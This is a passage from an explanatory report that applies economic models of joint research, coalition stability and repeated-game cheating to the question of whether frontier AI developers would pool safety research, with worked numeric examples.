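The data was also expensive to prepare. One interviewee's company had employed 600 to 700 people to label it. Interviewees accepted that road safety was a public good, but they considered the knowledge needed to achieve it proprietary.

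This precedent is discouraging for AI developers because a safety research pool would need some of the same information, such as how a firm labels its examples and where its methods fail. But crash records are closer to engineering than to fundamental research, and some interviewees were open to sharing lessons without sharing data. One described federated learning, in which companies improve a common model using their own data without giving up control of it.

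The study is small. Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, which may have favoured people willing to talk about company secrets, and the interviews reflect a Western viewpoint. They also record only what employees feared their companies would lose by sharing, not actual losses. The comparison with AI may also be too pessimistic. The closed-door post points out that self-driving cars can't go on the road until their makers demonstrate safety, whereas AI developers faced no such general requirement in 2025. Car developers therefore compete more on safety than AI developers do. If governments began to require similar proof for AI models, AI developers would have more reason to keep their methods secret.

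### How steelmakers' engineers traded know-how

In some industries, rivals have shared valuable knowledge without any formal agreement. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) documents this among American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest firms and six others chosen at random. All ten traded proprietary know-how, in some cases with direct competitors, and some even trained rivals' workers for free. He added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because others had named it as an exception, and it did not trade know-how.

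Engineers traded know-how informally. An engineer with a problem would call one at another firm, who would help if the information was useful but not vital to their own company and the caller seemed likely to be able to return the favour. Nobody kept accounts, but managers insisted that the exchange go both ways. Firms that did not trade got nothing, which made the know-how a club good even without a formal club.

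Von Hippel explains this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two firms each have one piece of know-how. A piece is worth *R* to a firm if both firms have it, and *R* + Δ*R* if only that firm has it. If both trade, each gets 2*R*. If both withhold, each gets *R* + Δ*R*. If only one withholds, that firm gets 2*R* + Δ*R* and the other gets *R*.

Suppose a safety finding is worth *R* to a firm even if its rival also has it, and an extra Δ*R* if the firm alone has it. In a single exchange, a firm always gains Δ*R* by withholding its finding. Over many exchanges, however, both firms do better by trading findings than by both keeping them secret if *R* is greater than Δ*R*. For example, if *R* is 3 and Δ*R* is 1, each firm gets 6 per exchange from trading and 4 from secrecy. If Δ*R* is 5, trading still gives 6 but secrecy gives 8.

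Von Hippel argues that most know-how gives a company little lasting advantage, because a competent rival could work it out with some time and money. Aerospace engineers told his team that they usually traded know-how freely, but stopped when a major government contract was coming up and resumed once it had been settled. Rivals had no time to solve the problem themselves before the contract, so exclusive knowledge was temporarily worth more. AI developers might similarly stop sharing research before a major model release.

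Safety hazards are a special case. Von Hippel suggests that chemical companies may all benefit from sharing what they know about the dangers of dioxin. In his model, Δ*R* could even be negative, as in the example above, where secrecy brought Firm A $40 million in sales but cost it $50 million in accident risk. Firm A would then do better to share even in a single exchange.

Similar informal trading may already happen in AI. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted in the closed-door post, said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". But that could also describe leaks, where the company that made the breakthrough gets nothing in return.

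### A model of sharing security information

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) considers two competing firms that can tell each other about security breaches and ways to prevent them. Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind the industry centres that the US government encouraged for this purpose. These centres are more like the Frontier Model Forum's exchange than like a research pool.

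Each firm first decides how much to spend on security and how much information to share, from none (0) to all (1). It then sets its price. These decisions change the demand for Firm A's product by

*T* − *kt* + *dts* − *g*

Here *T* is Firm A's own security spending, which attracts customers, and *t* is Firm B's, which draws some of them away at a rate *k*. *s* is how much Firm B shares, and *d* measures how much that sharing reassures Firm A's customers. The last term, *g*, is the cost to Firm A of possible leaks, which rises as Firm A shares more.

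In this model, when one firm shares or spends more, the other responds by doing more of both, provided that *k* is not too large. In an earlier model by Gordon and colleagues, sharing could instead lead firms to spend less and rely on each other's efforts. The main difference is that Gal-Or and Ghose assume sharing attracts customers as well as cutting costs. If *d* is negative, so that Firm B's sharing drives Firm A's customers away, neither firm shares anything.

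More surprisingly, firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, again if *k* is small enough. Sharing makes the rival's product more attractive, so the rival can charge more, and the sharing firm then faces less pressure to cut its own price. This helps both firms, but customers may pay more. The firms never share everything, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that leaks become very costly as sharing approaches its maximum.

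### Which safety results would firms share?

Neither account deals with AI, but each suggests which kinds of results a consortium could expect to receive.

| Safety result | Von Hippel | Gal-Or and Ghose |
|---|---|---|
| A practical lesson, such as which detectors fail on long inputs | Firms share it, because rivals could soon discover it themselves | Firms share it if it makes customers more confident in AI products |
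| A new attack that works on every firm's models | Firms share it, unless a defence would give one of them a large advantage | Firms share some details, but hold back those that would be costly if they leaked |
| A method that makes models much safer and more capable | Firms withhold it while exclusive use is worth more than a rival's know-how | Firms withhold it if helping the rival costs them customers |
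| Evidence that a firm's own model deceives users | Firms share it if a rival's accident would hurt them more than secrecy would help | Firms hold back, because a leak would frighten customers |

The two accounts differ most on the effect of competition. Von Hippel argues that fiercer competition usually makes exclusive knowledge more valuable and sharing less likely. Gal-Or and Ghose find that it can make sharing more attractive, but only because the firms compete on price. Frontier developers also compete to have the most capable model, and a company that shares a dual-use method could lose its lead. Von Hippel's account therefore probably applies better to dual-use research, while Gal-Or and Ghose's fits the vulnerability reports that developers already exchange.

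## What do economic models of joint research predict?

Since the 1980s, economists have built models of competing firms that do research together. In many of them, cooperation leads firms to do more research if much of the benefit would have reached their rivals anyway, and less if little of it would have. Fewer firms also tend to join in these models than would be best for society.

None of these models is about AI. In most of them, research lowers the cost of making a product. That assumption is reasonable for safety work that makes an AI model cheaper to run or easier to sell, such as a deception detector with fewer false alarms, but less so for work that prevents accidents.

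### Two firms that choose research and then output

The best-known model is in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Firms A and B sell the same product, and each decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. One unit of research by Firm A lowers its own cost per unit of output by 1 and Firm B's by β, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the spillover. If β is 0.2, Firm B gets a fifth of the cost saving without paying for the research.

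The market margin, *m*, is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost per unit before any research. The slope of demand, *b*, is how far the price falls when the firms sell one more unit. Doing *x* units of research costs γ*x*²/2, so doubling the research quadruples its cost.

It is easiest to start with the last decision. Once both firms have done their research, each picks the output that earns it the most, given the other's output. If a firm has done *x* units of research and its rival has done *y*, the firm produces

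[*m* + (2 − β)*x* + (2β − 1)*y*] / 3*b*

Before paying for its research, it earns *b* times the square of that output.

A rival's research lowers the firm's costs, but it lowers the rival's own costs more, so the rival produces more and drives down the price. The net effect on the firm depends on the term 2β − 1, so the firm gains from its rival's research when β is above ½ and loses when it is below.

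Now consider the research decision. If the firms decide separately, each adds research until one more unit would cost as much as it earned. When both do *x* units, one more earns 2(2 − β)[*m* + (1 + β)*x*]/9*b* and costs γ*x*. Setting these equal gives

*x* = *m*(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Suppose instead that the firms choose their research jointly to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers. Each firm's research then also has to reflect its effect on the other firm. This adds 2β − 1 to the 2 − β above, which makes 1 + β:

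*x* = *m*(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

Joint research exceeds separate research when 1 + β > 2 − β, or β > ½. The table shows the results for *m* = 10, *b* = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, decided separately | Research per firm, decided jointly | Profit per firm, decided separately | Profit per firm, decided jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
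| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 16.3 | 20.0 |

Cooperation raises profit in both cases, but it increases research at β = 0.8 and reduces it at β = 0.2. At the lower value, each firm's research mostly takes sales from the other, so the firms profit by agreeing to do less of it. Their total output falls from 8.8 to 7.9 and customers pay more. Because cooperation is profitable either way, firms' eagerness to cooperate is not evidence that they will do more research.

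D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also considered firms that collude on output as well as research. At β = 0.8, such firms would do even more research, 3.78 units each, because they would keep more of the gains. But they would produce only 8.4 units in total, compared with 8.8 if they didn't cooperate at all and 10.4 if they cooperated only on research. When spillovers are small, society does better if the firms don't cooperate. The original paper got this last result wrong because of a reversed inequality, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum.

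According to the erratum, β is normally higher for generic research than for applied development, because a firm finds it harder to keep the benefits of generic research from spilling over to other firms. Among cooperating firms, β also depends on how well they communicate, and reaches 1 if they share everything and can use all of it.

This supports pooling fundamental research and leaving engineering out. Any developer could use the finding that averaging detectors fail on long inputs, so β is close to 1 once rivals know about the finding. A detector tuned to Google's chips and user traffic would help a rival much less. But a finding that a company keeps secret has a low β until it is shared, however useful it would be to others. A consortium would therefore change β itself, as well as how firms decide on their research.

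### Sharing results without sharing decisions

Firms can share their research results, coordinate their research budgets, or do both. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that firms that share results but set their budgets separately make less technical progress and charge higher prices than firms that don't cooperate. They also found that firms generally produce the greatest total benefit when they share results and set their budgets together.

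The two-firm example above gives the same pattern. Suppose that β is 0.2 without sharing and 1 with it.

| Arrangement | Research per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2.63 | 3.16 |
| Joint budgets, no sharing | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| Shared results, separate budgets | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| Shared results, joint budgets | 4.00 | 8.00 |

When firms share all their research but set their own budgets, research no longer gives either firm an advantage over the other, so each spends less and relies on its rival's results. Both firms still prefer the arrangement because each one's profit rises from 12.3 to 16.3, but the increase comes entirely from lower research spending.

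Members of a safety research pool would share results but would probably keep control of their own budgets, so they could all contribute honestly and still do less safety research than before.

The effect on society depends on how much research leaked between the firms before they began sharing. Greenlee (2005), in *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures*, found that these ventures improve welfare when spillovers are low, and that banning them is better when spillovers are high. In the example, when the firms move from β = 0.2 to full sharing, they gain 8.0 between them and customers lose 1.7. When they start from β = 0.8, they gain only 0.3 and customers still lose 1.7. A pool is therefore most useful for research that companies currently keep secret, which is also the research they are least willing to share.

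The 8.00 in the last row is probably too optimistic. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) argues that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is questionable when spillovers are large, because it assumes increasing returns to joint research. In the example, two firms that spend 16 each and share everything both cut their costs by 8, while one laboratory with the whole budget of 32 would cut its costs by only 5.7. The model thus assumes that the two firms' discoveries never overlap. Two AI companies studying deception might well find the same thing, especially if they hired from the same small group of researchers.

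### Why basic research suits cooperation better

Sharing costs as well as results can stop members from cutting back. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, studied firms that agree to share both before a project begins. Suppose that six firms would each gain 2 from a project that costs 6. No firm would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each pays 1 for a net gain of 1.

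*Katz (1986)* (2016), a set of course notes on the paper, explains the model's four steps. Firms decide whether to join, members agree how to share costs and results, every firm chooses how much research to do, and then the firms compete for customers. Members can do more research if they share costs but knowledge spreads no further than before, and less if they share knowledge but not costs. When the whole industry joins and members can share results completely, splitting the costs equally leads them to do the amount of research that maximises their combined profit.

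Katz found that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society under four conditions:

- Firms don't compete fiercely in the product market. If they do, they have to pass most of their savings on to customers, so the industry has little reason to pay for research.
- Research would spill over even without an agreement.
- Firms are technically able to share most of what they learn.
- The agreement covers basic research rather than development.

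Basic research does better largely because it meets the other conditions. It spills over more, and its benefits are further from the products on which firms compete. In *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, Katz and Ordover (1990) reached a similar conclusion, which they called tentative: among direct competitors, joint decisions tend to increase research when firms can't protect their discoveries well and reduce it when they can.

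Frontier developers only partly meet these conditions. They could share most findings about why a safety method works, but they compete fiercely. An agreement to work on making detectors cheaper to run would be closer to development, and the models offer much less support for it.

According to the course notes, members can also use cost sharing to discourage one another from doing research, by setting the charge for it above its actual cost. This is less of a danger if each firm remains free to do research outside the agreement, as members of an AI safety pool presumably would be.

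Katz and Ordover add that many comparisons overstate the benefits of cooperation because they assume firms would share nothing without an agreement. Firms can license their discoveries after making them, and AI companies also publish some of theirs, so the benefit of a consortium is only what it adds to this existing sharing.

### How many firms join?

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists call the first property internal stability and the second external stability. Suppose each member of a coalition of *k* firms earns *I*(*k*) and each outsider earns *O*(*k*). The coalition is internally stable if *I*(*k*) is at least *O*(*k* − 1), since a firm that leaves becomes an outsider to a smaller coalition. It is externally stable if *O*(*k*) is at least *I*(*k* + 1).

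Members of a research joint venture may refuse to admit firms that want to join. Poyago-Theotoky (1995), in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, found that a venture is usually smaller than is best for society, which would be for every firm to take part. In her model, members share everything they learn, while outsiders get only what leaks. A new member brings extra research, but it also gains access to the group's results and becomes a tougher competitor. Beyond a certain size, the existing members would lose more from the added competition than they would gain from the research, so they admit no one else.

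*Coordination Costs* (Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak, 2006) simulates joint research when no knowledge leaks. In an industry of ten firms, members would limit the consortium to six, although nine would be best for society. With twenty firms, they would limit it to eleven, although sixteen would be best.

Ventures also take more effort to run as they grow. Falvey and colleagues cite interviews about 18 research ventures in car manufacturing, in which one participant complained of having to schedule meetings a year in advance. If each member's research costs rise in proportion to the number of members, the simulated venture in the twenty-firm industry shrinks from eleven firms to eight, although the best size is still sixteen.

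*Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998) models groups whose members coordinate their research but can't stop outsiders from learning as much as they do. A group that includes every firm is best for society but rarely forms, because each firm would rather stay outside and benefit from the others' work. *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS* (Heumesser, 2008) reports simulations from a later version of Yi's paper, written with Shin. When spillovers were between 0.6 and 1 (complete), industries of five or more firms never formed a group that included every firm. With six firms and complete spillovers, the largest group that held together had four members.

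If a consortium protects confidential information well, its members shut rivals out, but if it protects that information poorly, rivals choose not to join. An AI consortium could face either problem.

Yi also found that groups that can refuse applicants lead to more research than groups that anyone can join. Members of a large group each do more research than members of a small one, so a member of the large group might want to move to the small group and do less. If the small group can refuse, the large one stays together. Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, likewise found that agreements are easier to sustain when members can exclude others. The Frontier Model Forum has entry criteria, so it is closer to an exclusive group than an open one.

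These results mostly concern firms that make research decisions jointly. Greenlee found that when partners only share results, as in a research pool, large consortia are more profitable than small ones. If members can limit who joins, at most three separate consortia form in most cases. One pool of American developers and another of Chinese ones would be consistent with this result, though Greenlee's model does not include countries.

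In practice, joint research agreements seldom include every firm in an industry. Atallah (2000), in *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures*, cites a study of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which did. Firms also often choose partners one at a time instead of joining a single group. Hsieh, König and Liu (2025) model such choices in *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks* and find that subsidising particular collaborations can do more good than subsidising all of them equally.

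### How much leakage can a club survive?

A simpler example isolates the effect of leakage by leaving out competition for customers. Each member of a club of *k* firms contributes one finding. A finding costs 2 to produce and is worth 1 to every member, including the firm that made it, so no firm would produce one just for its own use. A share λ of the value leaks to each outsider.

A member gets *k* from the club's findings and pays 2 for its own, so it is left with *k* − 2. If it leaves and the others carry on, it gets λ(*k* − 1) for nothing. It therefore stays if

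*k* − 2 ≥ λ(*k* − 1)

With six members, staying is worth 4 and leaving is worth 5λ, so the club is stable if λ is at most 0.8. At λ = 0.9, leaving is worth 4.5, so members would leave. Rearranging the condition shows that the smallest stable club has (2 − λ)/(1 − λ) members, rounded up to a whole number.

| Share that leaks, λ | Smallest club that holds together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 |
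| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 21 |
| 1 | None |

The minimum number of firms rises fastest when leakage (λ) is already high. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 adds only one firm, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five, which brings the minimum to eleven. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and it might be hard to find eleven frontier developers with anything useful to contribute. If members published everything, λ would be 1 and no club could be stable on these terms.

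A club that is too small can lose all its members. If λ is 0.8 and there are five members, each gets 3 by staying and 3.2 by leaving. Once one leaves, the remaining four have even more reason to leave. A club of six attracts outsiders, since a seventh firm would get 5 by joining and 4.8 by staying out. In this example, the hard part is getting enough firms to join at the start.

Secrecy cannot reduce λ to zero, because outsiders benefit from a safer industry even if they never see the research. Suppose that 0.6 of each finding's value comes from a lower risk of accidents that would damage every AI company, and 0.4 comes from better products. Perfect secrecy would protect only the 0.4, so λ could not fall below 0.6 and the club would need at least four members. If half of the product benefit also leaked, λ would be 0.8 and the club would need six members.

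In Atallah's fuller model, sharing more within the group also causes more to leak out. Larger groups are more likely to share, because members have more to gain from one another and fewer outsiders to worry about. When leakage is low or moderate, members admit more firms as it rises. When it is very high, they stop sharing and the group shrinks considerably. If sharing costs nothing, firms generally share either everything or nothing.

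The club example assumes that the other firms keep contributing after one leaves. A firm that expected its departure to break up the club would have much more reason to stay. The example also assumes that every member contributes. A firm that stayed but secretly contributed nothing would get *k* − 1, which is 1 more than an honest member gets, regardless of the club's size or how much leaks. Keeping members in and getting them to contribute are therefore separate problems.

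### What the models leave out

All the models described here treat the benefit of research as private profit. Safety research may instead reduce the risk of an accident that hurts every company, which would make cooperation more attractive than the models suggest. In the two-firm example, joint decisions at β = 0.2 cut research from 2.63 to 1.59. But if each unit of one firm's research also saved the other firm 2, on average, by making an industry-wide scandal less likely, joint decisions would raise research to 2.78, even though β is well below ½. Firms deciding separately would still do 2.63, because they would ignore the saving to the other firm.

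Even then, the firms would count only their own losses and not the harm to the public, so a consortium could do more safety research than separate firms and still do far too little.

Most of the models also assume that firms which cooperate on research keep competing for customers, though there is some evidence against this. Sovinsky found that firms became less likely to join research joint ventures after a change in US antitrust policy. The probability fell by an average of 41% for makers of computers and semiconductors, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in oil refining. This suggests that some firms had joined partly to collude.

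The models also usually assume identical firms, although frontier developers differ in how much they know and how much they could learn from one another. *Endogenous Technology Sharing in R&D Intensive Industries* (2010) considers three unequal firms and finds that either the two most efficient share technology or all three do.

Finally, in these economic models, a small improvement brings a small increase in profit. But an AI developer may believe that even a narrow lead could let it dominate the industry for years. If so, it would have much more to lose by sharing a dual-use finding than the finding's effect on this year's costs would suggest.

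## When does breaking the agreement pay?

A member of a research pool benefits from cheating if its gains before the others notice are worth more to it than the sharing it loses afterwards. Some kinds of cheating can stay hidden for years, which makes them much harder to deter.

### Six ways to defect

| Breach | What the member gains | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding its best results | Sole use of its own finding, plus everyone else's findings | Barely, unless the finding turns up in a product or a former employee talks |
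| Delaying or thinning disclosures | A head start, or rivals who can't use the finding properly | Partly. The others see late or vague reports, but the firm can blame its workload |
| Using pooled findings for capability work | A better product from research that rivals shared for safety | Barely, because the same engineers may do both kinds of work |
| Leaking to outsiders | Goodwill or money from a partner, investor or government | Partly. The finding may surface elsewhere, but any member could have leaked it |
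| Hiring away members' researchers | Know-how that written findings leave out | Quickly, though it looks much like ordinary recruitment |
| Leaving after collecting | Everything shared so far, with nothing more to contribute | At once |

Withholding is hard to catch because the other members would have to notice that something is missing. If Firm A finds a better way to detect deception and says nothing, it looks to Firms B and C as if Firm A had little to report that quarter. When a member leaves, the others know immediately, but the departing firm keeps what it learned from them.

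Delays are harder to judge. Firm A could share its detector in January, wait until July to disclose which models the detector fails on, and say it spent those months checking. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may also defect without intending to, because it doesn't foresee the consequences of investing very little in safety. A member that cut its safety team to save money would soon contribute less to the pool, whether or not it meant to cheat.

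### How long can a breach stay hidden?

In the earlier two-firm example, each firm gets 3 if both share and 1 if both withhold. If only one withholds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, both withhold. Suppose instead they exchange findings every quarter, with no end date, and each shares until it discovers a breach, then withholds for good. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, calls this the grim strategy.

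Whether it works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a firm values next quarter's gain relative to this quarter's. A firm that always shares gets 3 every quarter, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Suppose instead that Firm A starts withholding and Firm B takes *k* quarters to find out. Firm A gets 5 in each of those quarters and 1 in every quarter after that, which is worth

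[5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ)

Sharing survives if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what Firm A gains each quarter while the breach is hidden, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once Firm B finds out. If Firm B notices after one quarter, δ needs to be only 0.5, so even a very impatient firm would share. If Firm B takes a year to notice, δ must be at least 0.84.

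| Quarters before discovery, *k* | Lowest δ at which sharing survives | Highest chance per quarter of the contest ending, if δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 3% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.6% |

A firm with a δ of 0.95 values a gain a year away at about 81% of the same gain today. It would keep sharing if a breach took up to 13 quarters to discover, but not 14. Misuse of pooled findings for capability work could easily stay hidden longer.

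These figures assume that a firm's payoff falls back to 1 a quarter when sharing stops. In practice, the firm would keep the findings it had already collected. If those findings let it earn 2 a quarter, δ would have to be at least 0.67 even if its defection were discovered after one quarter, and 0.90 if it were discovered after four. A pool may therefore become harder to hold together as its members learn more, unless old findings quickly go out of date.

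Delay also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which is about slowing AI development rather than pooling research. In their model, two firms can each race ahead or develop only as fast as safety progresses, and each firm's new models stay hidden from its rival until they are deployed. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't sustain restraint, however short the lag before deployment. At intermediate risk, restraint can hold only if the lag is below a critical length, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead that its rival can't undo. At high risk, restraint can hold at any lag. Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag in all three cases, so they might race even when restraint is possible.

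The high-risk result is probably less reassuring for a research pool, because a firm can withhold a safety finding and still use it to protect its own models, whereas racing exposes the firm to the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the lag. These evaluators might also notice when a company is withholding research.

### Why does the expected end matter so much?

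The contest between the firms may not go on forever. One of them could go bankrupt or merge with another, a government could forbid the exchange, or one firm could pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the others. If there is a chance *h* each quarter that this happens, a gain next quarter is worth only δ(1 − *h*) as much as a gain now, and the condition for sharing becomes

[δ(1 − *h*)]ᵏ ≥ 0.5

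If δ is 0.95 and defection is discovered after four quarters, sharing fails once *h* passes about 11%. That is roughly a 39% chance that the contest ends within a year.

Whether a firm cheats depends on its own estimate of *h*. Suppose Firm A and Firm B are identical except that A estimates *h* at 5% and B at 15%. The left-hand side is 0.66 for Firm A, which would share, and 0.43 for Firm B, which would cheat. Firm B gains as much as Firm A would from each quarter of withholding, but it thinks the contest is more likely to end before it is punished. A firm that is certain the contest will end within four quarters has nothing to fear from discovery. The member that expects the end soonest is therefore the most likely to defect, and if the others guess what it believes, they have less reason to share with it.

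A known end date makes cooperation even harder to sustain. If the consortium will expire after 20 quarters, neither firm has any future sharing to lose in the last quarter, so both withhold. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to gain from sharing in the 19th quarter either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter back to the first. Rasmusen distinguishes this from a constant chance of ending, under which the future looks the same however many rounds have passed. Uncertainty about the date does not help if the firms know that the end will come before some deadline.

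This distinction matters for AI because some people in the industry expect a decisive change within a few years. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI systems might soon be able to develop the next generation of models with little real human supervision, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company could believe this will settle the competition by 2030 at the latest, without knowing exactly when. In the model, such a company would have no reason to share even now. Askell and colleagues say that very rapid progress would make cooperation on responsible development more like a game played once.

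In experiments, people cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue. In one reported in *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots. They cooperated in 9.5% of first-round choices when the chance of another round was 10%, and in 76% when it was 70%.

### What if bad luck looks like cheating?

The calculations so far assume that Firm B eventually learns for certain whether Firm A cheated, but research is too unpredictable for that. A good team can go six months without a useful result, and outsiders can't tell that apart from withholding results.

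The classic model of this problem, Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), describes a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced too much, or only that demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the members compete hard for a fixed time and then cooperate again. This threat keeps everyone from cheating, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The members can't make an exception for weak demand, because a cheat could then blame demand too.

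An example shows what a research pool would lose this way. Suppose that when both firms share honestly, there is a 10% chance each quarter that one of them appears to be withholding. If one actually withholds, the chance is 60%. Whenever a firm appears to be withholding, both stop sharing for a while. The discount factor is again 0.95.

If every alarm ends sharing permanently, neither firm cheats, but an honest partnership lasts only ten quarters on average. Each firm's average payoff, with later quarters weighted less, is 1.69, compared with 3 if there were no false alarms. If the firms instead stop sharing for three quarters after each alarm and then resume, the average is 2.57 and neither firm gains by cheating. A two-quarter pause would be too short to deter cheating. The best punishment is therefore the mildest one that works. Without false alarms, a harsher punishment would do no harm,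 because the firms would never have to carry it out.

If honest firms set off the alarm more than about 27% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged, no suspension is long enough to deter firms from breaking the agreement. False alarms would reduce the value of continued sharing so much that firms would no longer forgo the gain from defecting to protect it.

A proportionate response matches the punishment to the suspected breach. If Firm A seems to have held back one finding, Firm B holds back one of its own. The simplest version is tit-for-tat, in which each firm does what the other did last time. It is less drastic than a permanent break, but one mistake can start a long cycle of retaliation. Firm B withholds because Firm A appeared to, then Firm A withholds in return, and each firm's payoff alternates between 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5. Rasmusen notes that Firm B would do better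 to ignore the first breach, which makes its threat to retaliate less believable.

Experiments suggest that some generosity helps sustain cooperation when errors occur. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, found that accidental errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a computer sometimes changed players' intended moves. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate after the first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing.

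A cheat can exploit a delay in acting on suspicions. If members waited one more quarter, raising *k* from four to five, the lowest δ at which the agreement holds would go from 0.84 to 0.87. That seems a minor drawback if dry spells are common, but it would be more serious for a firm that expected the contest to end soon.

A pool with three or more members can also suspend a suspected cheat while the others keep sharing. Two firms can't do this, since each punishes itself when it stops sharing. Rasmusen explains that with three or more players, cooperation generally requires some way to punish a cheat without punishing everyone else. But after a leak, the members may not know whom to suspect.

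### What makes cooperation easier?

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make AI developers more likely to cooperate on responsible development. Four correspond to the payoffs in the two-firm example, and the fifth, trust, is the probability *p* that the rival will cooperate.

The condition derived above leaves trust out, because it assumes that both firms begin by sharing. Suppose instead that Firm A thinks there is a probability *p* that Firm B will share until it discovers a breach, and otherwise expects Firm B to withhold from the start. If Firm B is a sharer, Firm A gains by sharing too. If not, Firm A gets 0 instead of 1 every quarter until it finds out. Sharing is worthwhile for Firm A if

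*p*(4δᵏ − 2) ≥ (1 − *p*)(1 − δᵏ)

If δ is 0.95 and discovery takes four quarters, *p* must be at least 13%. The table changes one number at a time from this baseline.

| Factor | What it means in a research pool | Term in the model | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Each firm expects the others to contribute | *p* | Sharing pays if *p* is at least 13% |
| Shared Upside | Pooled findings are very useful to everyone | The 3 for both sharing | Raising it to 4 lowers the minimum δ from 0.84 to 0.71 |
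| Low Exposure | A firm that shares alone loses little | The 0 for sharing alone | Raising it to 0.5 lowers the minimum *p* from 13% to 7% |
| Low Advantage | A firm that withholds alone gains little | The 5 for withholding alone | Lowering it to 4 lowers the minimum δ from 0.84 to 0.76 |
| Shared Downside | Every firm suffers if nobody shares | The 1 for both withholding | Lowering it to 0.5 lowers the minimum δ from 0.84 to 0.82 |

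The 13% threshold is low, but it rises quickly under less favorable assumptions. If there is also a 5% chance each quarter that the contest ends, *p* must be at least 34%. If a firm loses its lead when it alone shares, so that its payoff is −4 rather than 0, the threshold is 42% even without that risk.

Askell and colleagues also suggest that companies share with one another gradually. If each exchange is larger than the last, a company that cheats early gains little and loses the larger exchanges that would have followed. Making every exchange smaller would not help by itself, because it would shrink the gains from sharing and from cheating equally. Joint research can also build trust by letting each company see what the others are working on.

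Faster detection does not always strengthen trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop a dangerous race, but each suspects the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster news of a rival's stop can then make matters worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation than stop first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when the news travels fast enough. Members of a research pool could get stuck in a similar way, each waiting for a good contribution from the others before making its own.

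According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Is the model too pessimistic?

Real companies have options that the firms in the model lack, such as talking to each other. A member could explain a period without results by describing which experiments failed, which would itself be a useful contribution. In an experiment led by Rand and Fudenberg, players who could see their partners' intended moves as well as what accidentally happened cooperated about as much as players in games without accidents. However, a company's intentions are harder to see than a player's chosen move, and a firm that is withholding results can also describe failed experiments.

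Communication may also help when information arrives late. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) show in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate if they wait before responding. In one version of their model, the players also exchange non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

Reputation can make a breach less worthwhile. Members of a pool would probably also meet in the Frontier Model Forum and test one another's models, and a firm that cheated in the pool could lose the others' help in both. That would reduce its payoff after discovery to below 1. The steelmakers' engineers described earlier kept their exchange going without a contract, partly because the others soon stopped helping any firm that gave nothing in return.

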